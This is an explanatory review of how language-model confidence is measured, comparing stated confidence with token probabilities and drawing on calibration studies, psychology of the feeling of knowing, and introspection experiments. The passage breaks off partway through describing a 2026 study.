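# Verbalized confidence and token-probability confidence as a test of direct readout in language models

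## The two confidence signals and the question they raise

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. When it answers questions, a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, so researchers want to measure how confident the model is in each answer. They have two main ways to do this. They can ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, and the number or phrase it writes is its verbalized confidence. Or they can compute a score, called token confidence, from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer.

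Suppose a user asks a model which tiny principality lies between France and Spain. The model answers "Andorra", and when the user asks for the chance that this is right, it writes "95%". The network handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Let "Andorra" consist of three:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| And | .67 |
| or | .90 |
| ra | .96 |

These figures are illustrative, but real pairs can differ just as much. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, recorded both signals for OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions about common sense. Asked where one would worry about finding a cavity, the model chose "teeth" with a token confidence of .69 and a verbalized confidence of 1.00. Asked where "you" met your best friend since kindergarten, it chose "school" with a token confidence of .99 and a verbalized confidence of .20. The low number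 makes some sense, because a language model has no such friend and the question therefore has no right answer for it, although "school" is the obvious reply. Interpreting a gap like this requires knowing how each number is produced.

### How token probabilities become one score

Before each token, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so that P(i) = exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ). For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, "And" (for Andorra), "Mon" (Monaco) and "San" (San Marino), with logits of 3, 2 and 1, the powers would be 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2, and the probabilities would be .67, .24 and .09. The software then either picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities or takes the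 most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. It appends that token to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for the next position. The .90 for "or" is therefore the probability of "or" given the question and the preceding "And".

The product of the three, .67 × .90 × .96 = .58, is the probability of writing exactly this string. It shrinks with every token, so a ten-token answer has a probability of only .35 even if each token has a probability of .90. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) remove this effect of length by using the geometric mean as their main token score. This is the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens, also known as the length-normalized likelihood. It is .83 for the three-token answer and .90 for the ten-token answer. They also try the probability of the first token alone, here .67. This makes sense when the first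 token settles which answer the model gives and the remaining tokens only complete it, but makes little sense when the answer begins with a word like "The".

In multiple-choice questions, the model only has to write a letter, so Kumar and colleagues use the probability of that letter as the confidence, with two adjustments. A model may write "B" or "b", so they keep the most probable variant for each option. Then they divide the chosen option's probability by the sum over all the options. If A has .60 and the other options together have .30, the confidence in A is .60 / .90 = .67. The calculation leaves out the remaining .10, which is spread over tokens that name no option.

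So one run of the network can give "Andorra" a token confidence of .58, .83 or .67, and none of the three is defined as the probability that the answer is correct. They reflect how probable this particular wording is, so any probability the network gives to "The Principality of Andorra" leaves less for "Andorra", although both name the same place. The scores also hold only for one scoring context, which is the text before the answer when a researcher reads its probability.

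### Ways of asking

Kim and Kang prompt the model to give its best guess and then, in the same reply, a number between 0.0 and 1.0 for the chance that the guess is right. The prompt comes from a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and colleagues. In a variant, the model gives a whole number from 0 to 100 instead.

Kumar and colleagues ask the model for its confidence in a second prompt, after it has answered. The model chooses among six phrases, from "very certain" to "very uncertain", which the researchers convert to 1.0, .8, .6, .4, .2 and 0. They prefer phrases because they think different models may interpret a numerical scale differently, while people use words like "fairly certain" somewhat consistently in the text that models learn from. Their prompt also attributes the answer to "a language model" without telling the model that the answer is its own. They meant this to reduce any bias a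 model has towards its own output. This is an awkward choice for testing whether a model reads its own uncertainty, because the wording encourages the model to judge the answer as it would judge anyone's.

A researcher can also ask the model for its confidence before it answers. The number it gives is then a forecast of success and cannot depend on how the answer is worded. If the researcher asks afterward, the model can rate its answer against the question. Psychologists likewise distinguish prospective from retrospective judgments.

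Whether a model gives a usable number depends partly on post-training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, including by training it on people's preferences between replies. Post-training alters the network itself, so it can change the token probabilities as well as the stated number. When Kim and Kang gave their confidence prompt to base versions of five models, which had not been post-trained, many replies did not follow the requested format. The share of questions they could keep ranged from 12% for Ministral-3-8B to 97% for Qwen3.5-9B.

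P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues used in a 2022 study, falls between the two signals. A researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model gives to the token "True". The prompt asks about the correctness of an answer, as with verbalized confidence, but the score comes from the output probabilities, as with token confidence. For the principality, a P(True) of .81 would mean that the model gave "True" a probability of .81 when asked to judge the answer, whereas .58 was the probability of writing "Andorra" as the answer. Kim and Kang class P(True) with verbalized confidence because the model rates a proposed answer. The classification is reasonable, though with P(True) the model doesn't have to turn its assessment into a percentage, and the score keeps small differences that are lost in a round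 "95%".

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a confidence score. A score is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever scale it uses. An example with ten made-up answers, five of them right, is enough to compute the usual measure of each.

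| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Distance from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | 4 | 3 | .75 | .20 |
| .80 | 2 | 1 | .50 | .30 |
| .60 | 2 | 1 | .50 | .10 |
| .30 | 2 | 0 | .00 | .30 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The calculation sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and averages the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Each row of the table falls in its own bin, so ECE = .4 × .20 + .2 × .30 + .2 × .10 + .2 × .30 = .22. Because confidence exceeds accuracy in every row, subtracting overall accuracy (.50) from mean confidence (.72) gives the same figure.

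AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Chance level is .5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs, and a pair counts 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence and ½ if the two tie. Each of the three right answers at .95 beats four wrong answers and ties with one, for a score of 4.5. The right answer at .80 scores 3.5 and the one at .60 scores 2.5. The total is 19.5 out of 25, so the AUROC is .78.

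A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Subtracting .20 from every confidence in the table lowers ECE from .22 to .06 but leaves AUROC at .78, because the order has not changed. Giving all ten answers a confidence of .50 lowers ECE to zero, since half of them are right, but AUROC is then .5 and the score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE also treats a score as a probability of being correct, and Kim and Kang point out that a token score need not be one. Neither measure shows how a score was produced. A well-calibrated 80% could come from a reading of the model's internal state or from a sensible guess about how hard the question is.

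### The debate over human feelings of knowing

Psychologists studied this problem in people decades earlier. Someone who cannot recall a name may still feel sure of knowing it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether that feeling is accurate in two experiments with 22 and 16 people. According to Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, Hart's participants first tried to recall the answers to questions such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. They then predicted whether they would recognize the answers they had failed to recall, and took a multiple-choice test. Their predictions were fairly accurate; in later studies, accuracy was typically above chance but far from perfect. Hart took the feeling to be the output of a monitor that detects whether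 an item is in memory, and he thought such a monitor useful because it saves people from searching for what is not there. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares such a monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which shows that a file exists without anyone having to open it.

Koriat rejects the monitor. He argues that when people try to retrieve an answer, the feeling of knowing grows with how much information comes to mind and how easily it comes, whether it is right or wrong. Asked about the principality between France and Spain, a person who thinks of Liechtenstein may feel as sure as one who thinks of Andorra. Koriat had 30 students memorize strings of four consonants. After 18 seconds filled mostly with another task, they reported whatever letters they could and rated, from 0 to 100, their chance of recognizing the string among eight options. The average rating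 was 18 when they reported no letters and 88 when they reported four. With the number of correct letters held constant, more wrong letters went with a higher rating in 19 of 20 comparisons and with worse recognition in 15 of 19. A noisy monitor would miss some strings and falsely detect others, but noise does not easily explain why ratings rose so regularly with the number of wrong letters. The ratings were still very well calibrated. Koriat explains this by pointing out that 89% of the reported letters were correct, so a person with many letters in mind usually had the right ones.

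Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, moved from nonsense strings, which are an artificial test, to general-knowledge questions, including many that tend to draw wrong answers. The feeling of knowing predicted recognition when the answers that came to people's minds were mostly right, but the correlation vanished or turned negative when they were mostly wrong. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, extended the argument to judgments of learning, which are people's predictions of whether they will remember what they have just studied. Under the direct-access hypothesis, people read these predictions directly off the strength of the memory trace. A weak match between prediction and recall does not refute this hypothesis, because later recall also depends on other things. Koriat proposes instead that people infer their predictions from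 cues, and he counts confidence judgments among such inferences. Some cues lie in the material, such as how closely two words are related, and some in the conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions. Others are internal, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. A person who relies on internal cues draws on their own mental processing but is still making an inference, which complicates the contrast between direct access and inference.

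The same two possibilities exist for the model that wrote "95%" after "Andorra". The number may be a direct readout, meaning that the model's internal uncertainty about the answer caused it. Or it may come from cue-based inference, a new estimate based on features such as the topic, the familiarity of the terms and how plausible "Andorra" looks as an answer. Hart and Koriat could not inspect a memory trace, but researchers can read a model's token probabilities. However, those probabilities mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording, and the network may also carry uncertainty in other forms. The gap between 95% and .58 could therefore arise because the stated number did not depend on internal uncertainty, or because it depended on a different quantity from the one the researcher measured.

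## What direct readout and inference from cues each predict

A stated confidence of 95% in "Andorra" could arise in at least four ways. The model may read out the token probabilities that produced the answer. It may read out a separate evaluation of the answer that the network has already made. It may work out an estimate from the question and answer when the user asks for one. Or the number may be mostly a habit of phrasing learned in training that reflects little assessment of the answer.

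### Reading a decision and evaluating it

The distinction between reading out token probabilities and reading out a separate evaluation comes from research on human decisions. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) models a person who judges whether a stimulus is moving left or right and then rates the chance that the judgment was correct. The person receives evidence as a noisy number that averages +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, and answers "right" if the number is above zero.

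In a first-order model, confidence comes from this same number. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and both directions are equally common, the probability of rightward motion given evidence x is 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)), so evidence of 0.5 gives a confidence of 73%. Confidence never falls below 50%, because evidence that favored "left" would have made the person answer "left".

A second-order model has two such numbers, one that drives the choice and one used to rate confidence. They are usually correlated, but each has its own noise. The person has no direct access to the number behind the choice, so they must infer whether the choice was right from the second number and the choice they made. Fleming and Daw point out that this is the same computation as rating someone else's decision.

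Suppose the two numbers share no noise and the person has answered "right". With this much noise, people answer correctly 84% of the time, so the choice alone multiplies the odds of rightward motion by .84 / .16 = 5.3. If the second number is 0, it favors neither direction and confidence is 84%. If it is −1.5, the odds of rightward motion from that number alone are e^(−3), or about 1 to 20. Multiplying by 5.3 gives odds of .26 to 1, a confidence of 21%, so the person now thinks the answer was probably a mistake. This kind of error detection is impossible in the first-order model, which is the special case in which the two numbers are identical.

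The second-order model also predicts that people are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones when they rate their confidence after answering, because the answer carries information about the evidence behind it. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment with this pattern. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two later experiments in which ratings also improved once people had information about their own response. Average confidence fell, as the model predicts, in only one of them.

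Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, apply the distinction to language models. On their first-order account, the stated number reads out token probabilities. On their second-order account, it reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, using partly independent signals. They treat error detection as a key difference between the two, but a first-order readout has a floor of 50% only when there are two options. For an open question, the most probable answer may have a probability of only .30, which would give a first-order readout of 30%. If the software samples tokens at random, it may pick an answer with a probability of .05 when another had .80. A stated confidence of 5% would then look like error detection but only repeat the token probability. It would be better evidence of a separate evaluation if wrong answers got lower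 stated confidence than right answers with the same token probability.

### Estimates made on request, and habits

Even that result would not show when the model evaluated its answer. Kumaran and colleagues contrast two hypotheses. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the network computes no confidence while it writes the answer, and combines features of the question and answer only when prompted for a number. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it evaluates the answer automatically and stores the result for later use. For "Andorra", a just-in-time estimate might draw on facts that any other model could also use, such as that Andorra is a principality, that it lies in the Pyrenees and that small European states are a common quiz topic.

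Reading out a stored evaluation and making a fresh estimate could produce the same number for each question and differ only in what happens inside the network. A stored evaluation could also rest on cues. The stated number would then be a direct readout of an evaluation that was itself inferred, rather like the judgments Koriat attributes to internal cues.

The habit hypothesis rests on the fact that people often write about their own certainty and models learn from that text. Lindsey notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that training data include demonstrations of introspection, which a model can imitate without examining itself. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because its developers trained it to say so. It may likewise write "95%" because numbers like that tend to follow short factual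 answers.

Even when a model always writes the same confidence number, the probabilities it assigns to the possible digits may vary. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a measure that averages the values of the ten digits that could follow "0." in the stated confidence, weighted by their probabilities, with "9" counting as .95, "8" as .85 and so on. If "9" has a probability of .6, "8" has .3 and "5" has .1, the average is .88, although greedy decoding writes "9". The paper calls this measure "token probability", but it is a finer measure of verbalized confidence, because it uses the tokens of the stated number rather than those of the answer.

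The table sets out what each hypothesis predicts in its pure form.

| Source of the stated number | Relation to token confidence | Researcher changes the internal signal but not the text | Researcher substitutes another answer | Outside observer reads the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (first-order) | Same ranking, perhaps on another scale | Number follows the changed probability signal | Number follows the probability the model gives that answer | Observer does worse where its own token probabilities differ |
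| Separate evaluation (second-order) | Partial; a probable answer can get a low number | Number follows the changed evaluation | Number follows the network's evaluation of the new answer | Observer does worse if the evaluation uses information that is costly to get from outside |
| Estimate made on request | Only through shared causes, such as difficulty | No change, unless the network now represents the question or answer differently | Number follows how plausible the new answer looks | Equally capable observer does about as well |
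| Habit of expression | Weak or none | Little change | Little change | A record of the model's usual numbers does about as well |

Many single results fit several rows. If a researcher replaces "Andorra" with "Monaco", every hypothesis except habit predicts a lower number.

The sources can also mix. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, added vectors representing particular concepts to the activations of two large models, then asked each model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. One, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, and in none of 30 trials without one. It named the right concept in at most 14% of coherent replies, and three quarters of its 4,733 wrong names were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual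 and then guesses what it is. The injections also caused some plainly false reports, such as a feeling of having hands, but these were less frequent than reports of an injected thought in the layers they focused on. A stated confidence could be a similar mixture, in which an internal sign of trouble lowers the number and habit sets it at 85% rather than 40%.

### What a later token can retrieve

Whether a model can read out an earlier token probability depends on what the network carries from one token to the next. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a transformer turns the latest token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention gathers information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes the result. Each layer also stores two vectors for the token, a key and a value, so that later positions can find and retrieve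 information from it. The model computes the softmax probabilities only after the last layer.

The software then chooses a token and passes only that token's identity to the network as the next input. After the model has written "And", this input would be the same if the probability had been .20 instead of .67.

The stored keys and values offer another route. The .67 came from the activations at the position just before the answer, and later tokens can attend to that position. But Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) explain in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that each layer can use only what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. In a 60-layer network, attention in layer 60 uses the output of layer 59, so no later token can attend to the output of layer 60, which is where the logits come from. The output of layer 59 may hold much of the same information,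 however, so a later token could in principle approximate the earlier probability or retrieve some other sign of uncertainty. The architecture thus allows both kinds of direct readout but doesn't guarantee either.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) showed that information from a model's earlier activations can affect its later reports. They fixed the text of a first exchange and added a concept vector to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed that exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. Since the visible text was the same with and without the injection, any difference in the reply had to come through the stored keys and values. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from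 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, it raised the probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The model's answers to questions on which it is unreliable, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted, and in several conditions they shifted more. The size of the effect depends heavily on the prompt, and the experiment did not test confidence.

Attention also runs only backward, so a line break after the answer cannot attend to a later request for confidence. If the network represents confidence at that line break, and nothing earlier in the prompt mentioned confidence, then it evaluated the answer without any indication that a request would follow. Kumaran and colleagues use this constraint to test when a model computes its confidence.

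### Why calibration cannot decide

Suppose a model answers 400 questions, with 100 answers at each of four levels of token confidence. Its token confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the confidence it states is much higher.

| Token confidence | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| .55 | 55% | 90% |
| .65 | 65% | 93% |
| .75 | 75% | 96% |
| .85 | 85% | 99% |

The stated numbers average 94.5% and accuracy averages 70%, which gives an ECE of .245, compared with zero for the token scores. But each stated number is .735 plus .3 times the token score, so anyone who knows this formula can recover the token score exactly. Because the formula preserves order, the stated numbers are a perfect readout of rank on a badly chosen scale, and both signals have an AUROC of .65.

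Now suppose that a second model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about capital cities and 40 of 100 about medieval dates. It states 90% confidence for every capital and 40% for every date. Its ECE is zero, and its AUROC is .77 because most of its right answers are about capitals and most of its wrong ones are about dates. It beats the first model on both measures, although its stated numbers do not depend on its internal state on any question. A person with a list of its average scores by topic could produce the same numbers. The weakness shows only within a topic, where every question gets the same number and AUROC is .5.

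Studies of human confidence face the same problem. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, changing a person's beliefs about the noise in their evidence, but not the quality of that evidence, produced over- or underconfidence. They also found that first-order and second-order models both reproduce a common experimental pattern, in which stronger stimuli raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, so researchers cannot tell from this pattern which model produced it.

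### A sharper test

A test of direct readout needs two parts. The first checks whether verbalized confidence still varies with the internal signal when the visible features of the questions and answers are the same. The second model fails this part because it states 90% for every question about capitals, whatever its internal state. The first model passes if its token scores and stated numbers vary together across similar questions about one topic.

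Second, the stated number should change when a researcher changes the internal signal. A correlation alone could come from some visible feature that nobody thought to hold fixed. Lindsey's grounding criterion similarly requires that a description of an internal state depend causally on that state. He adds that the influence must not run through text the model has already written. For example, if an answer reads "Andorra, I think", the model can lower its stated confidence simply because of the words "I think".

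Changing the signal also requires care. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that push a model to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model may answer "love" only because of the stimulation, without recognizing any thought. Similarly, when a researcher adds a vector to change a model's uncertainty, the vector may simply raise the probability of writing "99". The researcher has to rule this out before treating the higher number as a report of lower uncertainty.

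### What an outside observer could extract

"Visible features" has to mean what an observer with equal resources could extract from the text. If it meant only the topic, almost any sensible estimate would seem to contain private information. If it meant the whole text, the first part of the test would have nothing to measure, because the text and the network's weights together determine every activation, so two runs on identical text have identical internal signals. Kumaran and colleagues rely on this when they put a model's earlier answer back in the prompt to study how the network rates it. This holds even when tokens are picked at random, because the chosen tokens become part of the text.

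*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison in its definition of introspection. A process counts as introspection if it yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. The process need not be perfectly reliable. Song, Lederman and colleagues also allow very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron, to be excluded.

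Song and colleagues propose the definition as an alternative to a less demanding one from Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, which requires only that a report be accurate and that the internal state cause it. They give the counterexample of an experimenter who measures a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person then reports a fever, the report is accurate and their body temperature caused it, but anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues also ran experiments in which models reported the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and they found no advantage for a model judging itself.

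By this definition, a model would be introspecting if it retrieved its uncertainty from stored activations that an outsider could measure only with much more computation, for example by training a probe. A model that estimates its confidence from the topic and the plausibility of the answer is not introspecting, even if it is well calibrated, because a comparable model could make the same estimate with the same amount of computation.

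This gives "visible features" a usable meaning, but a model can have either privileged access or direct readout without the other. If every model found the same questions hard, an outside model could predict the first model's uncertainty from its own. The first model would then have no advantage, even if its stated confidence were a perfect readout of its token probabilities. Conversely, a model that has learned in training that it is bad at dates may predict its own errors better than an outside model can, without using its internal state on the question at hand.

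The choice of observer therefore matters. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compare each model with others that closely resemble it, including models of the same design that differ only in their random starting weights. They measured each model's preference between paired sentences both from the probabilities it gave them and from its answers to questions such as which one is better English. If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. They found no convincing sign of this in 21 models. The same method would suit confidence, with token-probability confidence in place of sentence probabilities and verbalized confidence in place of the answers.

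### Token probability as an imperfect standard

All these tests need a measure of the internal signal. Token probability is an imperfect one, partly because it is split among different wordings of the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that a correct answer, such as "computer", can get a lower probability than a wrong one when some of the probability goes to another wording, such as "PC".

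Suppose the model gives "Andorra" a probability of .58 and "Monaco" .10, with the remaining .32 spread over other strings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competition between wordings of the same answer cannot change which listed answer wins. The condition is that the other strings have less total probability than the gap between the top two answers. The gap here is .48, so "Andorra" wins even if all the other strings are names for Monaco. But the total probability of the answer still depends on those strings. It is .58 if none of them are names for Andorra and .90 if all of them are. A model that states 90% may therefore look overconfident compared with its token score of .58 and yet be reading out the total exactly.

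Holtzman and colleagues correct for competition among wordings with the same meaning by dividing each option's probability by how likely it is in that kind of task before the model sees the particular question. This helps in choosing among options, but the result is no longer a probability, so a stated percentage can't be checked against it. A researcher could instead add up the probabilities of those wordings, but would have to judge which ones mean the same thing.

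Even that total would measure how likely the model is to give an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model may give a popular misconception a high probability because people repeat it often in its training text. In Kumar and colleagues' question about a best friend, GPT-4's token confidence of .99 in "school" was reasonable as a prediction of what a person would write, but its stated .20 was the better judgment of whether the answer was true of the model. That mismatch counts against a readout of token probability, but would be expected from either a separate evaluation or an estimate made on request. Agreement between the two signals is also ambiguous, because an obscure topic may lower the token probabilities and also serve as a cue that lowers the stated number, even if neither affects the other.

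## Calibration studies comparing the two signals

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a model's token probabilities are better calibrated than the numbers it states. Researchers often say they are, but this claim is based largely on early results from models without post-training, and those experiments did not ask the models for a percentage.

### Pretrained models and lettered options

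In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Apart from a brief look at post-trained versions, these models had only been through next-token pretraining. The prompt labeled the possible answers (A), (B) and (C), and the researchers compared the probability the model gave each letter with how often that letter was correct. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

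Pretraining favors this result because it pushes the model's probabilities toward the actual frequencies. The training penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose B is the right letter in 70% of the questions that look alike to the model, and the model gives B a probability of q. The average penalty is then −.7 ln q − .3 ln(1 − q), which is .61 when q is .70 and .93 when q is .95.

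Good calibration depended on the lettered format. Kadavath and colleagues would not have expected it without visible options, because the model splits probability among different wordings of the same free-text answer. Even replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

The model proposed answers to open-ended questions in trivia, arithmetic, math word problems and programming, then judged whether a given answer was true. P(True), the probability it assigned to the answer being true, separated right answers from wrong ones. It was also well calibrated when the prompt included examples of the task, though less so without them. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they mainly corrected the scale of the score. These results show that a pretrained model's output probabilities can be well calibrated, but not how a stated percentage would compare.

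### How post-training can damage token calibration

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that post-training worsened the calibration of the model's token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found the same general pattern when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, Meta's open model.

They attribute the damage to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the model for replies people prefer. This training encourages a model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer is right. In the example above, suppose a right letter gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The expected reward is .7q + .3(1 − q), or .3 + .4q, which is highest when q is 1, so the training pushes the model toward answering B every time, even though B is right only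 70% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, which limits the effect.

Probabilities sharpened by post-training may still contain the original information. Kadavath and colleagues found that their post-trained models looked miscalibrated but became fairly well calibrated on several tests after a single temperature adjustment, which divides every logit by the same constant. If a question has only two options and post-training has raised the probability of B from .70 to .95, dividing the logits by 3.5 brings it back to .70. One constant can correct the probabilities for many questions only if post-training has sharpened them all to a similar degree.

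### Stated numbers against sampled answers

Tian and colleagues then tested whether post-trained models could state better-calibrated probabilities. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, and the models answered in free text. In the basic version, a model gave one guess and its probability in the same reply.

Many of the most widely used models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers based the comparison score on repeated sampling instead. They sampled ten answers to each question and had another language model group those with the same meaning. The score was the share of answers in the largest group. If seven of the ten answers named Andorra in some form, the score would be .70. This method avoids splitting probability among different wordings, but ten samples give only a coarse estimate.

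The table gives the ECE of the sampled score, followed by that of the stated number.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | .140 / .068 | .256 / .234 | .451 / .389 |
| GPT-4 | .078 / .024 | .219 / .201 | .445 / .350 |
| Claude 1 | .074 / .049 | .216 / .265 | .432 / .440 |
| Claude 2 | .089 / .072 | .181 / .204 | .409 / .345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | .151 / .071 | .266 / .196 | .405 / .386 |

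The stated number had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It had the lower ECE in 14 of 15 when the model gave four guesses with a probability for each and the researchers kept the most probable one. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, so these values are not directly comparable with those of other studies.

Verbalized confidence's advantage depended on the prompt. When ChatGPT gave its answer first and its confidence in a second turn, its ECE on SciQ rose from .234 to .340, worse than the sampled score's .256. For ChatGPT, a sampled version of P(True) did worse than agreement among answers on all three datasets.

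The stated numbers had less of an advantage at ranking answers. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by adding answers from most to least confident and averaging the accuracy along the way. On this measure, the basic stated number beat the sampled score in only 8 of 15 comparisons. The measure also rises with overall accuracy, and the two methods can produce different answers to the same question, so it doesn't test discrimination cleanly. Still, the result suggests that much of the gain in calibration came from a better scale rather than better ranking.

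Temperature scaling did not remove the gain, however. For GPT-4 on SciQ, the scaled ECE was .084 for the stated number and .165 for the sampled score. Coarse sampling may have raised the sampled score's ECE. If all ten samples agree, their answer scores 1.00 and every other answer scores zero, so no temperature can lower the 1.00.

Miao Xiong and colleagues reached a different result in a 2024 study of ways to elicit confidence. Agreement among sampled answers did better than verbalized confidence, according to Kim and Kang. This comparison and the one by Tian and colleagues both used agreement among samples, so neither directly ranks verbalized confidence against the probabilities of an answer's tokens.

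### Token probabilities with a fitted threshold

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked four post-trained models short factual questions from Natural Questions, a dataset built from Google searches, and told the models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. They also scored each answer by the average log probability of its tokens. To compare these scores with the models' labels, they chose a cutoff using 20% of the questions and their correct answers, and counted every score above the cutoff as "certain".

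They also tested two of the models on questions about celebrities' families. Naming a parent's famous child is harder than naming a famous person's parent, because the training text contains fewer statements that give the parent first.

Ni and colleagues measured the share of questions on which confidence matched correctness, meaning a right answer marked "certain" or a wrong one marked "uncertain". They did not report ECE or AUROC. The last column below adds, for comparison, the score a model would get by marking every answer with the same word, whichever of the two scores higher.

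| Questions and model | Accuracy | Stated word | Token score with cutoff | Same word every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B | .30 | .45 | .73 | .70 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | .30 | .63 | .72 | .70 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 Instruct | .40 | .52 | .66 | .60 |
| Natural Questions, ChatGPT | .42 | .53 | .67 | .58 |
| Parents, GPT-3.5 Instruct | .55 | .64 | .68 | .55 |
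| Parents, ChatGPT | .58 | .62 | .77 | .58 |
| Children, GPT-3.5 Instruct | .15 | .72 | .86 | .85 |
| Children, ChatGPT | .13 | .68 | .88 | .87 |

Token confidence beat the stated word in every row, and for both models its lead was larger on the less common questions about children. Ni and colleagues conclude that models have a clear probabilistic grasp of what they do not know on these questions. But the cutoff was fitted using correct answers from the same dataset, which would show that almost all the models' answers were wrong. Calling every answer "uncertain" would have scored nearly as well, at .85 and .87. The larger lead on rare facts is therefore mostly evidence about the fitted cutoff.

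The results on questions about parents are stronger evidence for token confidence, since ChatGPT's result of .77 with that measure is well above the results for both its stated confidence and a constant reply. Ni and colleagues also compared the two measures without a cutoff and found that token confidence generally correlated more strongly with correctness.

### Newer comparisons on factual questions

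Kim and Kang used Tian and colleagues' one-reply prompt on five open post-trained models with seven to nine billion parameters, the newest being Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. They tested the models on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The token score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Stated confidence had an average ECE of .433, compared with about .31 for token confidence. Tian and colleagues reported the opposite result for GPT-4 with the same prompt on three of the same datasets, but the models here were much smaller, and the baseline used token probabilities instead of ten samples. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of .702, while token confidence averaged .568 or .757, depending on the scoring context.

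Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, compared stated confidence with token probability in GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They mainly study a prompt that encourages models to withhold doubtful answers, and they made this comparison to check whether stated confidence was usable for that purpose. The model answered 7,870 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, giving a letter and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. The token score was the probability of the chosen letter. They repeated each question ten times, took the most common letter as the answer and used the median of each score. They also tried five wordings of the prompt for each subject.

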